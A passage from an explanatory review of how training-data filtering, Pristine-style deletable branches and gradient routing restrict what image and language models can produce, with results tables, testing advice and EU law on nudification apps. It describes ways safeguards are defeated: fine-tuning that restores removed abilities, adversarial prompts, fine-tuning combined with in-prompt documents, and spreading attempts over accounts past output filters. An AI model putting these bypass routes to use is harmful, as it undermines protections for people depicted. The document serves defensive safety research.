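Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering had no measurable effect on image quality, while Sundara Rajan and colleagues found a clear loss. Both used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). Sundara Rajan and colleagues also trained models on CC12M, a web collection of about 12 million captioned images, and scored how well the models followed detailed prompts. The scores below are comparable only within a row.

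| Training data | What the filter removed | Measure | Trained on everything | Trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million generated images | 1.2% of images | FID (lower is better) | 27.9 | 28.1 |
| CC12M | About 38% of images | Prompt following (higher is better) | 84.21 | 79.30 |
| ImageNet, keeping dogs | 869 of 1,000 classes | FID | 7.92 | 10.72 |
| ImageNet, keeping a random mix | 850 of 1,000 classes | FID | 10.56 | 18.32 |

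The difference comes mostly from how much training data was removed. Friedrich and colleagues deleted about one image in 80, whereas the dogs-only model never trained on a picture labeled as a bird, a truck or a musical instrument.

Losing variety seems to matter more than losing images. When Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on a random eighth of their images, which kept some of everything, its FID was 26.3, slightly better than with the full set. What remains also matters, because the two ImageNet filters removed similar numbers of classes but quality fell much more with the random mix. Pictures of other dog breeds probably help a model draw a poodle much more than pictures of a space shuttle do.

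The dogs-only model drew the requested kind of dog about as often as the full model, in 80 per cent of cases compared with 82. But its pictures matched the rest of the caption less well, scoring 0.48 compared with 0.68. Its training data lacked the general information about scenes, materials and arrangements that the forbidden pictures would have supplied.

Removing a narrow category therefore does little harm to a model's other outputs, but removing a broad ingredient of a composite concept may do more. Friedrich and colleagues also relied on overall scores, which could have missed changes like those Creţu and colleagues found for playgrounds and mothers.

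### Training on everything and deleting part of the model

*Pristine Models* tries to avoid this trade-off. A photograph of a garbage truck can teach a model about sunlight on metal as well as about garbage trucks. Sundara Rajan and colleagues therefore train on the photograph but try to confine what the model learns about the truck to weights they can delete.

They begin by splitting the captions. A language model divides each one into the name of the main subject and a description of everything else, so "a brown Chihuahua standing on grass" becomes "a Chihuahua" and "a brown object standing on grass". The generator's attention layers, which relate words to parts of the picture, have three separate sets of weights, or branches. The shared branch receives the description without the name, for every training picture. The safe branch receives the names of allowed subjects, and the unsafe branch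 receives the names of forbidden ones. For each picture, the model adds the output of the shared branch to that of whichever other branch applies:

new signal = old signal + shared update + (safe or unsafe update)

Training otherwise proceeds as usual. Before release, the developer deletes the unsafe branch. If a user then asks for a garbage truck, the name goes to the safe branch, which was never trained on it. In some of the paper's examples, the model responds to a forbidden request by drawing a dog.

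In an experiment with handwritten digits, for example, researchers treated 0 to 4 as allowed and 5 to 9 as forbidden, and included thick strokes only among the forbidden digits. Captions such as "a thick digit 9" assigned thickness to the shared branch and the digit to the unsafe one. With the unsafe branch removed, the model could draw a thick 4, which was not in its training data, but not a 9. Compositional generalization undermines data filtering, but it is useful here because it lets the model apply harmless knowledge to allowed subjects.

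The table compares a model trained on all the data, one trained only on allowed data, and a Pristine model without its unsafe branch. Every row except the last shows how often a model produced forbidden content.

| Test | Trained on everything | Allowed data only | Pristine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden ImageNet classes, requested by name | 67% | 2% | 0% |
| The same classes, described without the name | 32.3% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
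| Adversarial prompts, ImageNet | 33.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Restricted categories, CC12M | 29.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Copyrighted characters, CC12M | 33.0% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| Quality of allowed ImageNet classes (FID) | 7.92 | 10.72 | 8.35 |

The Pristine model recovered most of the lost quality. Its extra weights do not explain the gain, because enlarging a model trained only on allowed data did not improve its FID. The best concept-removal method in the comparison reduced the success rate for named forbidden classes to 7 per cent, but its FID of 12.43 was worse than that of simple filtering.

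The Pristine model matched the filtered model when users asked for a forbidden class by name, but it produced restricted content more often in the harder tests. On CC12M, it did so about 15 times as often as the filtered model, though still far less often than the model trained on all the data. Some knowledge of the forbidden subjects evidently reached the remaining weights.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues do not report testing their method against fine-tuning or guidance by an outside model. There is little reason to expect it to resist either one better than data filtering does. At best, a Pristine model resembles one that never trained on the forbidden classes, and 200 pictures were enough to teach such a model a new character. A Pristine model may do worse, because its shared branch trained on every forbidden picture with only the name missing. The method also requires the developer to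 hold the restricted material, which is illegal for some content.

### Reserving weights for restricted knowledge

Gradient routing applies a similar idea, mainly to language models. The gradient determines how each training example changes each weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to block parts of the gradient so that selected examples change only selected weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed a stricter version as part of Anthropic's research on removing dangerous knowledge.

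The developer reserves a small part of the weights in every layer of the model for the restricted subject. Text labeled as restricted changes only the reserved weights. The program switches those weights off for some of the text labeled as harmless, so that the model learns to work without them. The remaining text can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

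The main advantage of gradient routing is that it tolerates labeling errors. A document that a filter misses trains the whole model, but with gradient routing it mostly changes the reserved weights, apparently because they already handle its subject. To test this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabeled amount. This leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

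A second experiment removed biology from a Wikipedia-trained model with 254 million weights. At any given level of general knowledge, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained with either of two filters, a looser one that removed only biology and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method required about 5 or 6 per cent more computation. Restoring the missing ability took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the stricter filter, compared with 85 million for the looser filter and 13 million for an unlearning method applied after training.

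Gradient routing therefore resisted tampering as well as filtering did, but not clearly better. The token counts also depend on how researchers run the fine-tuning. Each step in this experiment used 260,000 tokens, more than Glarou and Jaggi needed in total to undo document filtering in their largest model. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and they expect a user could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

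Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A vetted laboratory may need a model with knowledge of virology that the public version should not have. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several removable modules, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run replaced five separately filtered models. In models with 50 million to five billion weights, the results were close to those of filtering.

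The modular models also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered ones, but the test used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on more tokens would partly restore the restricted capabilities. According to AE Studio's post *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the research is preliminary and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

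### Deciding what to remove

All these methods depend on a definition of the restricted category, and definitions often overlook text inside images. Newer image generators can draw legible signs and captions. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, found that four of them would draw insults, slurs and sexual terms. Two detectors designed for unsafe scenes flagged 6 to 46 per cent of these images, depending on the detector and the generator. Software that read the words and passed them to a toxicity classifier flagged 50 to 91 per cent. It often missed words with small spelling mistakes that people could still recognize. Other words were offensive only because of the picture around them.

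Existing safeguards also struggled with offensive text in images. One method, which dampens the parts of a network associated with toxic language, garbled harmless words almost as badly as offensive ones. Filtering the training data is unlikely to work either, because a model that has learned to draw letters can combine them into words it has never seen. A developer therefore needs to check the writing in finished images or change how the model draws text, which Kumar and colleagues attempted by fine-tuning only the layers responsible for writing.

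For a composite concept, the developer must also choose which part to remove. Creţu and colleagues removed children, which also affected images of mothers and playgrounds. Stability AI removed explicit images, which made its model worse at drawing people. A developer can look for such side effects before training by counting the other subjects in the images a filter flags. It also helps to remove a part that the model can't easily approximate from the remaining data.

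A filter's false alarms can remove far more data than the restricted content itself. Suppose that restricted content makes up 1 per cent of a collection and a filter has a recall of 94 per cent. It deletes

0.94 × 1% + false-alarm rate × 99%

of the collection. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless images, it deletes about 6 per cent of the collection. If it wrongly flags 35 per cent, it deletes about 36 per cent. Judging by the model trained on a random eighth of its dataset, a large collection can spare many images if the false alarms are scattered. They do more harm when they are concentrated in one subject, so a developer should check which harmless images the filter removes before raising its recall.

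Creţu and colleagues also suggest reducing the conflict by finding out which images teach a model the restricted concept. A distant figure in a crowd may contribute little, in which case a filter could leave such images in the training data and focus on removing the clear ones.

### Restricting the other components

In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, changing the text encoder lowered the unsafe rate at least as much as filtering the images did. But safety training can damage an encoder. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues report in *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) that Safe-CLIP is about 22 per cent less accurate than the original CLIP at classifying images it was not specifically trained to classify.

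They blame the way Safe-CLIP pairs each unsafe caption with a single safe replacement. In one example, it paired a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with one about a cake next to some fruit. Their version picks the safe caption closest in meaning and recovers up to 8 per cent of accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues measured almost the same image quality with Safe-CLIP as with ordinary CLIP, so the damage may matter less for generating images than for classifying them.

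Labeling an image and its caption together as unsafe can also mislabel safe content. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) examined pairs that AI models had generated as unsafe examples. In 39 per cent of them, only the image or only the caption was unsafe, and in another 9 per cent neither was. A caption about fraud, for instance, may produce a picture of an ordinary office. The researchers label images and captions separately and change only the encoder's response to the unsafe ones. They report fewer harmful outputs than with earlier safety-trained encoders, in image generation and in a model that describes images.

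A developer that releases a guide model alongside its generator should filter the guide's training data too, as OpenAI did for GLIDE (filtered). People can still use another guide with an open-weight generator, so tests of such a generator should include guidance by the strongest suitable model publicly available.

### Testing and monitoring

Safety test results for a newly trained model can be out of date by the time it is released. After brief fine-tuning on harmless pictures, the model Friedrich and colleagues had trained on the cleanest data became almost as unsafe as one trained on heavily contaminated data. Developers should repeat their tests after each later stage of training.

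Testers should also try deliberately fine-tuning an open-weight model with both small and large amounts of data. They should combine attacks, because *Deep Ignorance* found that fine-tuning together with documents in the prompt defeated even models with both data filtering and circuit breaking. For image models, they should include adaptation to a particular person, because filtering made no significant difference to the results once Creţu and colleagues had adapted their models this way.

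A developer that keeps the weights closed can monitor use and limit the number of attempts. Suppose a service adds an output filter that blocks 95 per cent of restricted images. The models of Creţu and colleagues had success rates per prompt of about 63 per cent without data filtering and 22 per cent with it. A user would need about 94 attempts without data filtering, and 271 with it, to have a 95 per cent chance of getting one restricted image past the output filter. Under a daily limit on attempts, data filtering would make the user wait about three times as long.

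Data filtering would not help in the same way if the service suspended accounts after a fixed number of blocked images, because the output filter blocks about 19 restricted images for every one it lets through, however rarely the model makes them. The example also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If the developer uses the same detector to clean the training data and to check the outputs, both steps will tend to miss the same kinds of images. Creţu and colleagues point out that a determined person may also spread the attempts over several accounts.

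### One layer or false assurance

Filtering is useful as one layer of protection because it can reduce risk with little loss of quality and is hard to remove. Friedrich and colleagues compared training on a dataset that was 5 per cent unsafe with training on one from which they had removed every flagged image. On adversarial prompts, unsafe output fell from 28.2 to 18.3 per cent, about a third, with no measurable loss of quality. Users of an open-weight model also cannot turn off filtering that was done before training. Layers are most useful when they have different weaknesses, as data filtering and circuit breaking did in language models.

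The case against restriction is that a developer who believes a filtered model cannot produce restricted content may skip other safeguards, or release weights it would otherwise have kept closed. Routine testing may not correct this belief, because Friedrich and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models behaved alike on ordinary prompts.

It is unclear whether developers relax in this way, because none of the ten in Kamachee and colleagues' survey reported testing a model after harmful fine-tuning, whether or not they reported filtering. The risk of false assurance comes mainly from vague claims. If developers also stated how many attempts still produce the restricted content, and how fine-tuning changes that number, customers and regulators would have a realistic idea of how much protection the restriction gives.

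### What the law requires

A ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary pictures of people into fake nude ones, has applied in the European Union since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators added it to the AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July.

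Data filtering alone is unlikely to satisfy this ban, which concerns what an app does, regardless of its training data. As with Grok, users supply the victim's picture, so removing that person from the training data does not protect them. Removing explicit images should make the model worse at the task, but Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced nudity after such filtering, and an app's maker can fine-tune an open-weight model to restore the lost ability. The developer of a general image model could still cite filtering as one precaution, alongside checks on uploaded pictures and outputs.

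Other EU guidance treats filtering as a method developers can use. Creţu and colleagues cite the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for meeting duties under the AI Act, as one document that discusses it. Criminal law applies separately. Many countries already prohibit photorealistic AI-generated abuse images that show the likeness of real children, but they differ in how they treat drawings and other fictional images. A filter designed around one country's definition may therefore miss material that is illegal in another.

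The law also limits how developers can check their own compliance. Friedrich and colleagues could not legally train or test models on illegal content, and they warn that their "unsafe" label is not a legal category. Their classifiers' scores, whether low or high, are not evidence of whether a model complies with the law. They conclude that determining this would require legally compliant evaluations and review by qualified experts.
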